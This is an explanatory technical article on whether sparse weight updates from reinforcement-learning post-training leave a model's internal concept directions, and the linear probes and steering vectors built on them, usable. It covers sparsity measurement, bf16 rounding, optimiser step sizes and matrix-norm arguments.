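# Do sparse weight updates from reinforcement learning leave a model's concept directions intact?

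## What is the claim that few changed weights mean unchanged concepts?

A large language model takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It computes these probabilities using weights and activations. Weights are the billions of values that training adjusts and that then stay the same for every input. Activations are the values the model computes from its weights and the current text, so they change with every prompt. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside such models, deals mostly with activations, and several of its tools are little more than a single direction in the space of possible activations. Developers keep training their models, and each round of training changes weights, so a tool built before a round may not work after it.

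Most language models today are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, computes an update and adds it to the list. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they usually use "activation" to mean its value at one layer and one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries, so one can picture an activation as a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

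Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a first model, and post-training then shapes its behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to reproduce example outputs. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a reward signal grades them, and training makes the well-graded answers more likely. The grade can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is right. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* that SFT constrains the whole reasoning process, while RL typically grades only the outcome. The model that a training stage starts from is its base model, and the model it produces is a successor. The base model of an RL run has often already been through SFT.

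### A probe for harmful requests

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, built a monitor that flags prompts asking for help in doing harm. The monitor was built from XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Both kinds use the same alarming words, so a keyword filter does poorly at telling them apart. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, while its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person.

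To find a concept direction, researchers run safe and unsafe prompts through the model and record the residual stream at one layer (Tsatsos averaged it over the last eight tokens). They then subtract the mean activation for safe prompts from the mean for unsafe prompts. The result is the direction in which activations for inputs with the concept differ, on average, from activations for inputs without it.

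A linear probe is a classifier fitted to the same data. It has a vector *w*, with one entry per activation coordinate, and an offset *b*, and it scores an activation *h* as *w·h + b*. Fitting chooses *w* and *b* so that unsafe prompts tend to score above zero and safe ones below. The vector *w* need not equal the difference of the means, because fitting also accounts for how much the activations vary within each class.

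Steering uses a direction to change the model's behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) replaces the activation *h* with *h + a‖h‖w*, where *w* has length one, ‖*h*‖ is the length of the activation and *a* sets the strength of the push. The added vector is called a steering vector, and the difference of the class means is a common choice for it. Adding the harmful-request direction while the model processes a harmless prompt should make it respond more as it would to a harmful one, and subtracting the direction should do the reverse.

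### The inference and its hidden premises

Suppose a developer trains the auditor's model further with RL on maths problems and releases the result. One might argue that the auditor doesn't need a new probe because RL changes few weights, so the activations barely move, the concept directions stay the same, and the tools built for the base model still work.

The claim starts from a finding in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after RL and found most weights effectively unchanged, whereas SFT changed nearly all of them. Applying this finding to a new model requires assuming that "unchanged" weights are identical, but the paper counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. It also requires assuming that the new model's RL run resembles those in the paper,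 which found dense updates in some runs whose training data was far from what the model would have written unaided.

The claim that few changed weights leave activations nearly unchanged assumes that the number of changed weights determines the size of their effect. A layer multiplies its input *h* by a matrix of weights *W*. If training turns *W* into *W + D*, the output for the same input moves by *D·h*. Update sparsity is the share of entries in *D* that are zero. It doesn't measure how large the other entries are, which parts of *h* they multiply, or what happens when the shift from one layer enters the next.

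The step from activations to concept directions assumes that a movement that is small relative to the activations is also small relative to the gap between the two classes. As an invented example, suppose activations have length 100 and the mean harmful and mean harmless activations are only 2 apart. Training then shifts each harmful activation by 1, at right angles to both the activation and the old concept direction, and leaves the harmless ones unchanged. Every harmful activation keeps a cosine of 0.99995 with its former self (a cosine of 1 means the same direction), but the concept direction rotates by about 27 degrees. Real residual streams are prone to this problem because, as Tsatsos notes, they contain a few coordinates with very large values that dominate a raw cosine. For SFT, there is evidence that the problem occurs in practice. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine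 Tuning* (2026) reports consistent disruption of features unrelated to the training objective, even though the activation space looks undisturbed.

The last step of the argument goes from an unchanged direction to a working tool, and it assumes that the tool depends only on the direction. A probe also has an offset. If RL shifted every activation by the same amount along the concept direction, the difference between the class means would not change, but some harmless prompts could now score above zero and be flagged as harmful. A steering vector depends on even more, because its effect passes through the layers after the one where it is added, and RL has also updated those layers.

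The conclusion can be true even if one of the premises is false. A concept direction might turn while the old probe still separates the classes well enough, as Tsatsos found for successors produced by SFT. But someone who relies on the sparsity figure alone, without testing the successor, needs every premise to be true.

### Where versions of it appear

None of the researchers discussed here claims to have proved the chain of reasoning from few changed weights to unchanged concepts, and most assert only part of it. Mukherjee and colleagues write that RL may preserve a model's pretrained abilities better than SFT does, "possibly by updating substantially fewer parameters". Their statement is about abilities, which are measured by test scores, and a model could keep its scores while the internal directions behind them shifted.

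Tsatsos comes closer to the auditor's question by naming the assumption behind reusing a probe. The "preserved-representation assumption" is that a successor keeps the base model's representation of harmfulness closely enough for a fixed linear classifier to keep working. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that models trained by RL alone had activations almost identical to those of their base models, and noted that this is consistent with the sparsity result. But tiny changes to every weight could also leave activations almost identical, so the observation does not show that sparsity is the cause. Tsatsos does not claim that it does, and dropped these models from the main study because a model that has barely changed cannot test whether a probe survives change. An appendix adds that these models are not evidence about RL in general.

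*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Xia, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents DiRL, an RL method that rewards a model for exploring new lines of reasoning and assumes that a concept direction stays intact during training. The direction separates prompts calling for reasoning from prompts calling for recall. DiRL computes it once, on the initial model, and holds it fixed throughout RL. Xia and colleagues justify this without mentioning sparse weights. They argue that the training objective's KL penalty, which discourages drift from a reference model's output probabilities, preserves the overall geometry of the residual stream. From there the argument is the same as the one from sparse weights, but it also assumes that constraining a model's outputs constrains what happens inside it. The KL penalty and sparse updates are largely independent starting points, since Mukherjee and colleagues found that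 the penalty hardly affects how many weights change. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) calls the idea behind DiRL the fixed-direction assumption. Nabi found that such a direction turned a long way during RL in one small model, and argues that researchers should measure a direction's stability before relying on it.

Some papers rely on this assumption in practice. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits probes for truth on the activations of an unmodified model and then applies them to fine-tuned versions of it. It keeps a layer's probe only if the probe separates true from false statements almost perfectly on its training data. This filter is sensible, but it uses only base-model activations, so it can't show that the probe still works after fine-tuning. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) finds that steering vectors trained on one model usually keep some of their benefit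 in a closely related model. It recommends reusing vectors from a related base model to improve performance with little compute.

### The case for believing it

The argument relies on the fact that a transformer's activations depend continuously on its weights. As the change in the weights shrinks towards zero, so does the change in every activation, so the auditor's old probe is safe to use after a small enough edit. It is unclear whether real RL updates are that small, and the number of changed weights is relevant only if those weights have not moved far.

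There are also reasons to expect RL in particular to leave a model's concepts mostly unchanged. It trains on answers that the model produced itself, and Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that learning from sequences that already have high probability requires little adjustment. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that RL mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas SFT on a stronger model's outputs can force it to build new ones. If that is right, there is little reason to expect RL to move the representation of a harmful request. Two groups that examined representations directly found evidence for this view. Shi and colleagues trained SFT and RL models from the same starting point on the same data and concluded that RL largely preserves the base model's representations. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn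 from Reinforcement Learning?*, found that the drift was small, gradual and concentrated in late layers. These results support reuse better than the sparsity figure does, because they don't require an inference from weights to activations.

Without the inference, an auditor has to retrain each probe for every successor model, which means collecting labelled prompts, extracting activations and fitting again. Tsatsos notes that each of the four base models in the study acquired at least two successors within months. Retraining one probe on a public prompt set is not much work, since a few hundred examples are enough. The work grows with the number of concepts and releases, and some concepts, such as deception, are harder to label than a blunt request for harm. However, much of this work is avoided only if the auditor trusts the old probe without checking it. Checking it on the successor also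 requires labelled prompts, and once the auditor has those, fitting a new probe takes little more effort.

### Four things "stable" can mean

People who say that a concept survived training may have any of four measurements in mind, and these can disagree.

The simplest version of the claim is that the activations stay the same. This can be tested by giving the model identical prompts before and after the update and comparing the vectors at a given layer. Nabi defines representation drift as one minus the average cosine between the matched pairs, so zero means no change of direction on any prompt. The measure uses no labels, so it does not refer to any concept. If the activations at a layer were identical, any probe at that layer would give the same scores for both models. Steering could still have different effects, because the layers above might have changed.

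In a narrower sense, the claim is that the concept direction is the same in both models. One can test this by taking the cosine between the two models' differences of class means, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The result depends on how the activations are scaled and how the direction is computed. Tsatsos divides both models' activations by the base model's standard deviation in each coordinate so that a few huge coordinates don't determine the cosine. One can also compare the weight vectors of two probes instead of the mean differences, but the two kinds of vector don't fully agree even within a single model. Nabi found an average cosine of about 0.85 between them in the base model.

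The auditor needs to know whether the probe is as accurate as before. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A transferred probe is fitted on the base model and applied unchanged to the successor. An own probe is fitted afresh on the successor and indicates how well a probe could do there. A high AUC for an own probe shows that some direction in the successor still separates harmful from harmless requests, which Nabi calls decodability, but it doesn't show whether the auditor's old probe points in that direction. AUC also ignores the alarm threshold, so a transferred probe can rank prompts perfectly and still flag too many of them.

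Finally, a direction can have the same effect when used for steering. To test this, an experimenter adds the base model's vector to the successor's activations and checks whether behaviour shifts as it did in the base model. Stronger steering changes more than the target concept, so for a fair comparison Sadeghi and Becker measure how far each intervention disturbs the model's predictions on neutral text and compare directions at an equal amount of disturbance. In the three models they studied, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was not the one that best steered it. A good AUC on a successor therefore does not guarantee that the old steering vector still works there, and the only way to find out is to add the vector and measure what the model does.

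## How sparse are RL updates, and what does the figure count?

Mukherjee and colleagues give a formula for update sparsity, the share of weights that training leaves unchanged. With *n* for the number of weights, *θ⁰* for the list of their values before training and *θ¹* for the list afterwards, it is

sparsity(*θ⁰*, *θ¹*) = 1 − ‖*θ¹* − *θ⁰*‖₀ / *n*

where ‖·‖₀ counts the entries of a list that are not zero. If training changes 2 billion of a model's 8 billion weights, the update is 75% sparse. The successor is not itself a sparse network, because changing a few entries in a list without zeros normally gives another list without zeros.

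Using the formula requires deciding how close two numbers must be to count as the same and which two points in training to compare. Published figures for RL range from 36% to about 99%, and these choices account for much of the spread.

### The first measurements

Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten RL-trained models with the checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) that their training had started from. They found 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged at a tolerance of 10⁻⁵. One of the ten, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained by RL on a pretrained model with no SFT in between, and 86.0% of its weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps (updates of the weights). With SFT, only 6% to 15% of weights were unchanged.

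The same contrast appears within the training of a single model. Tulu 3 8B, from the Allen Institute for AI, started as Llama-3.1-8B, went through SFT, and then trained on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. SFT changed at least 85% of the weights, and this preference stage changed under 19%. In the 70B version, the preference stage changed under 5%.

RL updates can fall outside the range of 68.5% to 96.0%. An appendix to the same paper lists another preference-trained model, mistral-orpo-alpha, at 53.2%. It also gives 76.4% for a successor of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the main table puts at 86.5%. Even the lowest of these numbers is far above the SFT figures, but the gap varies more than the main range shows.

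### Familiar data and the label "RL"

Mukherjee and colleagues use "RL" broadly, and their sample includes both GRPO and DPO (direct preference optimisation). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. In DPO, the model writes nothing during training and learns from ready-made pairs to prefer one answer over the other. Both gave sparse updates, so the researchers looked for a shared cause. They suspected it was the familiarity of the training text, meaning how much probability the model already assigns to it.

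They tested this by separating familiarity from the training method. In one control, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned by ordinary SFT from its own answers, filtered to keep the good ones. This update was 91.2% sparse. A version that repeated the cycle of generating, filtering and training gave 69.4%. The other control used DPO on unfamiliar data. Developers usually run SFT on similar data before DPO, so that the preferred answers are already familiar to the model. In two models that had skipped this step, DPO left only 6.8% and 7.7% of the weights unchanged, compared with 81.4% for Tulu 3 8B, which had gone through it.

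In all six runs that Mukherjee and colleagues tabulate, the update was sparse when the training data was familiar and dense when it was unfamiliar. Predictions based on the label "RL" would have been right for only two of the six. An auditor who knows only that a successor model went through "RL" therefore can't assume that its update was sparse, and would do better to ask what text it trained on.

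The KL penalty matters much less. GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave 69.8% sparsity with it and 68.8% without. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, also matters much less.

One weakness of the controls is that several of the models are public checkpoints from different developers, and the comparison does not list their learning rates (the setting that scales the size of every update). If developers who train on unfamiliar text also use higher learning rates, some of the effect that Mukherjee and colleagues attribute to familiarity is due to the learning rate. Later work gives reasons to take this possibility seriously.

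### When two weights count as equal

Developers usually store and run large models in bf16, a 16-bit number format. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent, which fixes the power of two just below the number, and seven "mantissa" bits hold the number's position between that power of two and the next. Each such interval has 128 positions, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. The gap is about 0.00006 near 0.01 and about 0.000008 near 0.001.

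With a fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵, the test registers any change to a stored weight of 0.01, because that weight can't change by less than 0.00006. A weight of 0.001 can move to the neighbouring stored value, a change of nearly 1%, and still count as unchanged. The tolerance therefore hides changes to small weights only. The appendix of Mukherjee and colleagues gives the sparsity of twelve models at several tolerances, and the effect of the tolerance varies widely between models. Six of the models are shown below, with the training method in brackets. KTO and SimPO are preference methods like DPO. In PPO, as in GRPO, the model generates its own answers.

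| Successor model | Unchanged at 10⁻⁸ | Unchanged at 10⁻⁶ | Unchanged at 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B (KTO) | 71.8% | 73.1% | 96.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (SimPO) | 59.4% | 60.3% | 89.1% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B (PPO) | 52.5% | 53.2% | 80.8% |
| Tulu 3 8B (DPO) | 76.0% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B (DPO) | 87.6% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B (GRPO) | 68.1% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

At a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, almost any change in a stored value counts as an update, and the average sparsity of the twelve models drops from 81% to 69%. Eurus, the sparsest model at 10⁻⁵, becomes less sparse than both Tulu models because about 23% of its weights moved by more than 10⁻⁶ but no more than 10⁻⁵.

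Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with one that scales with the weight. They count an old value *w* and a new value *ŵ* as equal if

|*ŵ* − *w*| ≤ 0.001 · max(|*w*|, |*ŵ*|).

Two different bf16 values always differ by more than 1/256 of the larger one, or about 0.4%, so only identical stored values pass. They point out that under the old test's fixed tolerance, a weight could double from 0.000001 to 0.000002, passing over more than a hundred bf16 values, and still count as unchanged.

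With the stricter test, Zhu and colleagues found that RL left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged, and SFT left between 0.6% and 18.8%. The gap between the two methods remains even when both start from the same model. An RL run on maths starting from Qwen3-14B-Base left 68.3% of the weights unchanged, and an SFT run on maths from the same model left 18.8%.

These RL figures are lower than the original ones only partly because of the stricter test. That test lowered the figures for the twelve models in the table's source by 12 percentage points on average, and none of them fell below 50%. The five lowest RL figures in Zhu and colleagues' sample, from 36.3% to 53.8%, all come from successors of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion weights. The highest, 91.7%, comes from a successor of a 30-billion-weight model. Mukherjee and colleagues also noticed that larger models in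 a family tend to have sparser updates, as the two Tulu models illustrate.

The right test depends on what an auditor wants to know. The exact test shows whether two files hold the same numbers. For estimating the shift in activations, a tolerance that ignores very small changes isn't unreasonable, because the shift depends on the absolute size of the changes. But the tolerance can ignore changes to a fifth of the model's weights at once, and the count doesn't show whether these changes cancel or add up.

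### How dense gradients produce sparse updates

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how many stored weight values change at each training step. In their setting, one machine trains the model and repeatedly sends new weights over the ordinary internet to other machines, which generate answers with it. They wanted to save bandwidth by sending only the values that had changed. They trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights with GRPO on competition maths problems, for 400 steps each. On average, about 99% of the weights had the same bf16 value after a step as before it.

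For each weight, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the push that would improve the training objective. Miahi and Belilovsky found that fewer than 1% of the gradients were exactly zero, so at each step nearly every weight receives a push, even though nearly all of them keep their stored values.

RL updates are sparse because of how the trainer turns gradients into stored weights. It keeps a 32-bit copy of every weight, called the master weights. The Adam algorithm tracks running averages of each weight's recent gradients, *m*, and of their squares, *v*, and moves the master weight by *η · m/√v*, where *η* is the learning rate. If the gradient holds steady, *m/√v* equals 1 and the update equals *η*, whatever the gradient's size. The ratio can't exceed 10 under the default settings, and it reached only 6.57 on a sequence of gradients that Miahi and Belilovsky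 designed to inflate it. At a typical RL learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a weight therefore moves by roughly 0.000003 per step.

Before the next forward pass (the computation from prompt to output), the trainer rounds the master weights to bf16. A stored value changes only when its master weight crosses the midpoint between that value and a neighbouring one. Miahi and Belilovsky call the interval that rounds to one stored value a rounding cell. The cell's radius, half the gap between neighbours, is at most 1/256 of the weight.

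Their example is a weight of 0.01. The cell radius is then about 0.01/256, or 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is 13 times the size of an update. A master weight that starts in the middle of its cell would need about 13 steps in the same direction to change the stored value. But 0.01/256 is the upper limit for the radius. The gap between stored values near 0.01 is 6.1 × 10⁻⁵, so the exact radius is 3.05 × 10⁻⁵ and ten or eleven steps are enough. In either case, the stored value stays the same at most steps, even if every update goes in the same direction.

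Smaller weights have smaller cells, so a single update of 3 × 10⁻⁶ can typically move a weight out of its cell only if the weight's magnitude is below about 256*η*, or 0.00077. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined for size, between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights were larger than this. From this alone, one would expect roughly 95% to 98% of weights to look unchanged after a step. The measured 99% is a little higher, which they attribute to updates that alternate in direction and to small weights whose master copy sits well inside its cell.

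On this account, sparsity should fall when the learning rate rises, because the updates grow while the cells stay the same size. Miahi and Belilovsky raised the learning rate from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps of each run. Per-step sparsity dipped to a low of about 98% during those steps, then recovered as Adam's running averages settled. Zhu and colleagues also raised the learning rate and report that the sparsity largely disappeared, but they give no figures.

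RL developers have limited room to raise the learning rate. In Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ made training unstable, and they note that RL typically uses lower rates than SFT. RL updates may therefore be sparser than SFT updates partly because RL takes smaller steps, and the controls for data familiarity do not rule this out.

The number format matters as much as the learning rate. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, that the sparsity mostly vanishes when the weights are stored in 32 bits, where the gaps between neighbouring values are tens of thousands of times smaller. Miahi and Belilovsky project that about 99.7% of weights would look unchanged per step if the receiving machines used an 8-bit format, and about 99.85% if they used a 4-bit format. They calculated these figures from the rounding arithmetic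 and did not train models in those formats. In each case the gradients and master weights would be the same, and only the final rounding would differ.

### Untouched weights or hidden small updates?

Mukherjee and colleagues took unchanged weights to be ones that training had not updated. In a run of PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps of reasoning, they classed about 72% of the model's weights as never updated, 8% as receiving updates that cancelled out, and the remaining 20% as a "subnetwork" that training changed consistently. But comparing saved checkpoints in bf16, as they did, can't distinguish a weight that received no update from one whose updates were too small to change its rounded value. Zhu and colleagues say that their learning-rate result directly challenges the idea that sparsity comes from zero gradients. Miahi and Belilovsky's gradient counts are also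 evidence against that idea, although they come from GRPO runs, not PRIME.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that rounding alone cannot explain why so many weights end a long run where they began, and they reject the idea that RL pushes on all weights about equally. The training software they used keeps the optimiser's records and adds up gradients in 32 bits, so small updates can accumulate. The arithmetic from the previous example supports them. Over 400 steps, pushes of 3 × 10⁻⁶ in a constant direction would move a weight by 0.0012, which is about forty times the cell radius at 0.01. A weight near 0.01 that still has its old value at the end can't have been pushed steadily in this way. On their account, rounding hides small movements, but the structure of the pretrained model determines which movements stay small.

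This reply holds only if the weights themselves, and not just the optimiser state, are accumulated in 32 bits. Miahi and Belilovsky point out that when the weights are stored only in bf16, any update too small to cross a rounding midpoint is lost. A weight could then be pushed steadily in one direction for the whole run and never change.

Pushes can also cancel by chance. If each push were equally likely to go up or down, a weight would typically drift by about 3 × 10⁻⁶ × √400, or 6 × 10⁻⁵, over 400 steps. That is two cell radii for a weight of 0.01 and one for a weight of 0.03. Random noise and rounding together would leave a sizable fraction of such weights unchanged, so unchanged weights at the end of a run aren't by themselves evidence of a special mechanism.

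Zhu and colleagues' better evidence is that separate runs changed many of the same weights. They compared which positions had changed in five RL successors of the same 1.5-billion-weight model, trained on different data with different algorithms. Within the weight matrices of one layer, 55% to 60% of the positions that either of two runs changed were changed by both, against 37% to 47% expected by chance. Rounding alone would produce some of this agreement, because all five runs started with the same small weights, and small weights change most easily. Zhu and colleagues do find that small weights are over-represented among the changed ones. Rounding is clearly necessary for the sparsity, then, but it is still unclear how much of the remaining pattern needs another explanation.

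The disagreement matters less to an auditor who has only the released files. If the developer releases the successor in bf16, saving the file rounds the master weights and erases any changes too small to show in bf16. The weights that pass the exact test are then identical to the base model's, so none of the change in activations comes from them. Mukherjee and colleagues also showed that freezing such weights does little harm. They repeated a DPO run and a PRIME run, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The repeated runs matched the originals on 94.0% of the weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and on all of them within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. Their average test scores were slightly higher than those of the originals.

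According to Zhu and colleagues, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that using 32-bit weights removed most of the sparsity without improving performance on the task. If a run that changes nearly every weight and a run that changes few of them end up similarly capable, the number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much training changed the model. And if RL does tend to leave concept directions intact, it presumably does so in the 32-bit run too, where there is little sparsity to explain it.

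### One step and a whole run

The 99% figure compares weights one step apart, while the 36% to 96% range compares a finished model with its starting point. The per-step figure determines how much data a trainer must send after each update. Only the whole-run figure measures the difference between the auditor's base model and its successor, so the per-step claim that "RL changes 1% of the weights" doesn't help determine whether an old probe still fits.

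The share of weights changed over many steps can't be calculated by multiplying the share changed in one step. Miahi and Belilovsky compared weights 32 steps apart and found that fewer than 3% differed. If each step had changed a fresh, randomly chosen 0.5% of the weights, about 15% would have differed. The same weights must be changing repeatedly, and many of them are presumably master weights that lie close to the midpoint between two stored values and flip back and forth between the two. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar pattern over longer intervals in 21 checkpoints from the PRIME run. On average, 7% of the weights differed between consecutive checkpoints. Twenty random draws of 7% would have changed about 77% of the weights, but the finished model differed from its starting point in only 23%.

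Sparsity declines as training goes on, though the sources differ on how far. In the PRIME run, it fell slowly and then seemed to level off at around 80%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a sparsity of 86.0% after more than 20 times as many steps. Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that training length affects sparsity mostly early in a run. They consider it unlikely but possible that all of their models are severely undertrained, in which case sparsity could fall further with much more training.

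The re-measurement makes their conjecture harder to accept. The lowest shares of unchanged weights that Zhu and colleagues report for RL, 38.4% and 36.3%, come from two versions of ProRL, a project that deliberately prolonged RL on the 1.5-billion-weight model. The first version trained for more than 3,000 steps. Three other models made by RL from the same starting model, using only maths or code, kept between 45.5% and 53.8% of their weights. In Zhu and colleagues' own run on this model, the share of changed weights grew from step 240 to step 720 and again by step 1,200. However, ProRL's data also covered science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, and this greater variety could also have lowered the share of unchanged weights. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 86.0% comes from the lenient 10⁻⁵ test and a far larger model, both of which tend to raise the figure.

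An auditor who built a probe on that 1.5-billion-weight model would find that more than 60% of the weights had changed in its ProRL successors, even if each training step changed only about 1% of them.

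## Does changing few weights limit how far activations can move?

It does so only if something also limits the size of the changes. When RL turns a weight matrix *W* into *W + D*, the output for an input *x* moves by *D·x*. The spectral norm of *D*, written ‖*D*‖₂, is the largest factor by which *D* can stretch any vector. It follows that

‖*D·x*‖ ≤ ‖*D*‖₂ · ‖*x*‖

and the two sides are equal when *x* lies along the direction that *D* stretches most. The number of changed weights does not appear. Suppose one weight in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix moves by 0.5 and the other 16.8 million stay the same. The spectral norm of that change is 0.5. If every weight rises by 0.00001 instead, the spectral norm is 0.041. The second update has no sparsity at all, and its worst-case effect is twelve times smaller.

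The number of changed weights does matter once the size of each change is capped. If *k* weights change, each by at most *d*, the spectral norm of the update is at most *d*√*k*. Because this limit grows only with the square root of *k*, cutting the share of changed weights from 100% to 10% lowers it by a factor of only 3.2, while making every change ten times smaller lowers it tenfold.

### A sparse change can have full rank

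The rank of *D* is the number of independent directions in which it can move the output. A low-rank change can push activations only within a small subspace, so it doesn't affect a probe whose direction is perpendicular to that subspace. But a sparse change can have high rank. Changing every diagonal entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix alters only 0.024% of its entries, and the change has the full rank of 4,096. A change to all 16.8 million entries can also have rank one, if every row of *D* is a multiple of the same row.

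The arrangement of the changed weights also affects the norm. If all 4,096 diagonal entries change by *d*, the spectral norm is *d*. If RL instead changes all 4,096 entries of a single row by *d*, the spectral norm is 64*d*. In both cases, an input in a random direction would typically move by about *d* times its length. Only the worst case differs, because an input that lines up with the changed row would move by 64*d* times its length.

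Mukherjee and colleagues measured the rank of RL updates in four models. Averaged over each model's matrices, it ranged from 99.2% of the maximum for a Llama-3 8B model trained with KTO to 99.8% for Tulu 3 8B. They conclude that the changed weights, though few, span almost the whole space that the matrices can represent. This high rank is less informative than it looks, though it means that the updates can push activations in nearly any direction, which may worry an auditor.

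Rounding alone can make a weight change full rank. Suppose training adds 0.000004 to every master weight of a 2 × 2 matrix, a rank-one change, and the two diagonal weights are about 0.0005 while the other two are about 0.02. Rounding to bf16 keeps the change to the smaller pair and erases the change to the larger pair, so the stored change is diagonal and has rank two, the maximum. In a large matrix, the small weights follow no simple pattern, so rounding will almost always turn a low-rank change into one of full or nearly full rank.

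Rank also doesn't measure how strongly a change acts in each direction. A matrix stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. The stretch factors are its singular values, and the largest is the spectral norm. Rank counts the singular values that are not zero. Suppose one singular value of *D* is 1 and the other 4,095 are 0.0001. *D* has full rank, but the first direction accounts for 99.996% of the sum of squared changes, so for practical purposes *D* moves activations along one line. A better measure is the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. The stable rank is about 1 here and 4,096 for the diagonal change, and an average rank of 99% is compatible with either.

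Experiments with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) suggest that RL does not need a high-rank change. LoRA keeps *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the model uses *W* + *γBA*, where *γ* is a fixed scale. At rank one, *B* is a single column and *A* a single row. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, 2025) compared LoRA with ordinary full training by using RL to train Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems, with a range of learning rates for each setting. The best rank-one run matched the accuracy of the best full run, within the noise of RL. On a larger set of harder problems, Qwen3-8B-Base learned at almost the same pace with LoRA at different ranks as with full training.

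Thinking Machines had expected this result from a rough estimate of how much information training provides. If each graded answer provides one bit, training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provides 320,000 bits, and a rank-one adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters to store them in. However, all the RL tasks were mathematical, and adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the other matrices, even with the same number of parameters.

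Zhu and colleagues accept that low-rank adapters can match full training in RL, "at least in the short run". *Structure Over Scale* goes further and questions whether reasoning requires expressive, high-rank updates. In its GRPO experiments with moderate batch sizes, raising the adapter's rank past a threshold made the model collapse beyond recovery. Thinking Machines saw nearly identical progress across ranks when it used the best learning rate for each, so the collapse may depend on training settings.

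If a rank-one run and a full run learn equally well, the model probably doesn't need the 99% rank of full RL updates to learn what it does. That doesn't make rank-one updates safer for old probes. A rank-one change moves every activation along the same line, by an amount that depends on the input. If harmful prompts move further than harmless ones, the difference between the class means gains a component along that line.

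### The same sparsity, very different norms

Suppose RL changes a random 10% of the entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, each by an amount *d*. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel for any input. The spectral norm of a large random matrix with mean-zero entries is about twice the standard deviation of its entries times the square root of its width, which here is 2 × 0.316*d* × 64, or about 40*d*.

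If all the changes have the same sign, they add up. For an input of length one whose 4,096 entries all equal 1/64, each output coordinate sums the effects of about 410 changed weights and moves by 410*d*/64, or 6.4*d*. Across all 4,096 coordinates, the output moves by 6.4*d* × 64, or about 410*d*. The worst-case shift differs by a factor of ten between the two cases, although the sparsity is 90% in both.

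If the changes are only partly structured, the norm falls in between. If the changed 10% of weights fills entire rows, the norm is about 84*d* even with random signs. This matters because Zhu and colleagues found that RL changes cluster in bands of rows and columns. A dense update can also have a smaller norm than a sparse one. For example, changing every weight by a quarter of *d* with random signs gives a norm of about 32*d*.

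The size *d* varies more than the arrangement does. The smallest change bf16 allows to a weight near 0.01 is 0.00006, while a steady push at a typical RL learning rate could move the weight by 0.0012 over 400 steps. The smaller value with random signs gives a norm of 0.0025, and the larger value with equal signs gives 0.49. A matrix of this shape with random entries of typical size 0.01 has a norm of about 1.3. So an update with 90% sparsity can be negligible next to the matrix or have more than a third of its norm. The upper end is extreme because it requires a tenth of the weights to move steadily in the same direction for the whole run, but 90% sparsity doesn't rule it out.

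### Limits that come from RL itself

Zhu and colleagues give a reason to expect small norms that has nothing to do with how many weights change. They argue that a single step can change the model's output probabilities only slightly, because RL trains on the model's own answers and many algorithms also clip large changes in the probability of a token. If the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is at most *K*, then for small steps, approximately,

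‖*Δ*‖ ≤ √(2*K*/*μ*)

where *Δ* is the list of all weight changes in that step. The curvature *μ* is the least sensitivity of the outputs to weight changes among the directions that the update uses. The spectral norm of the change to any single matrix can't exceed ‖*Δ*‖, so the same limit applies to it.

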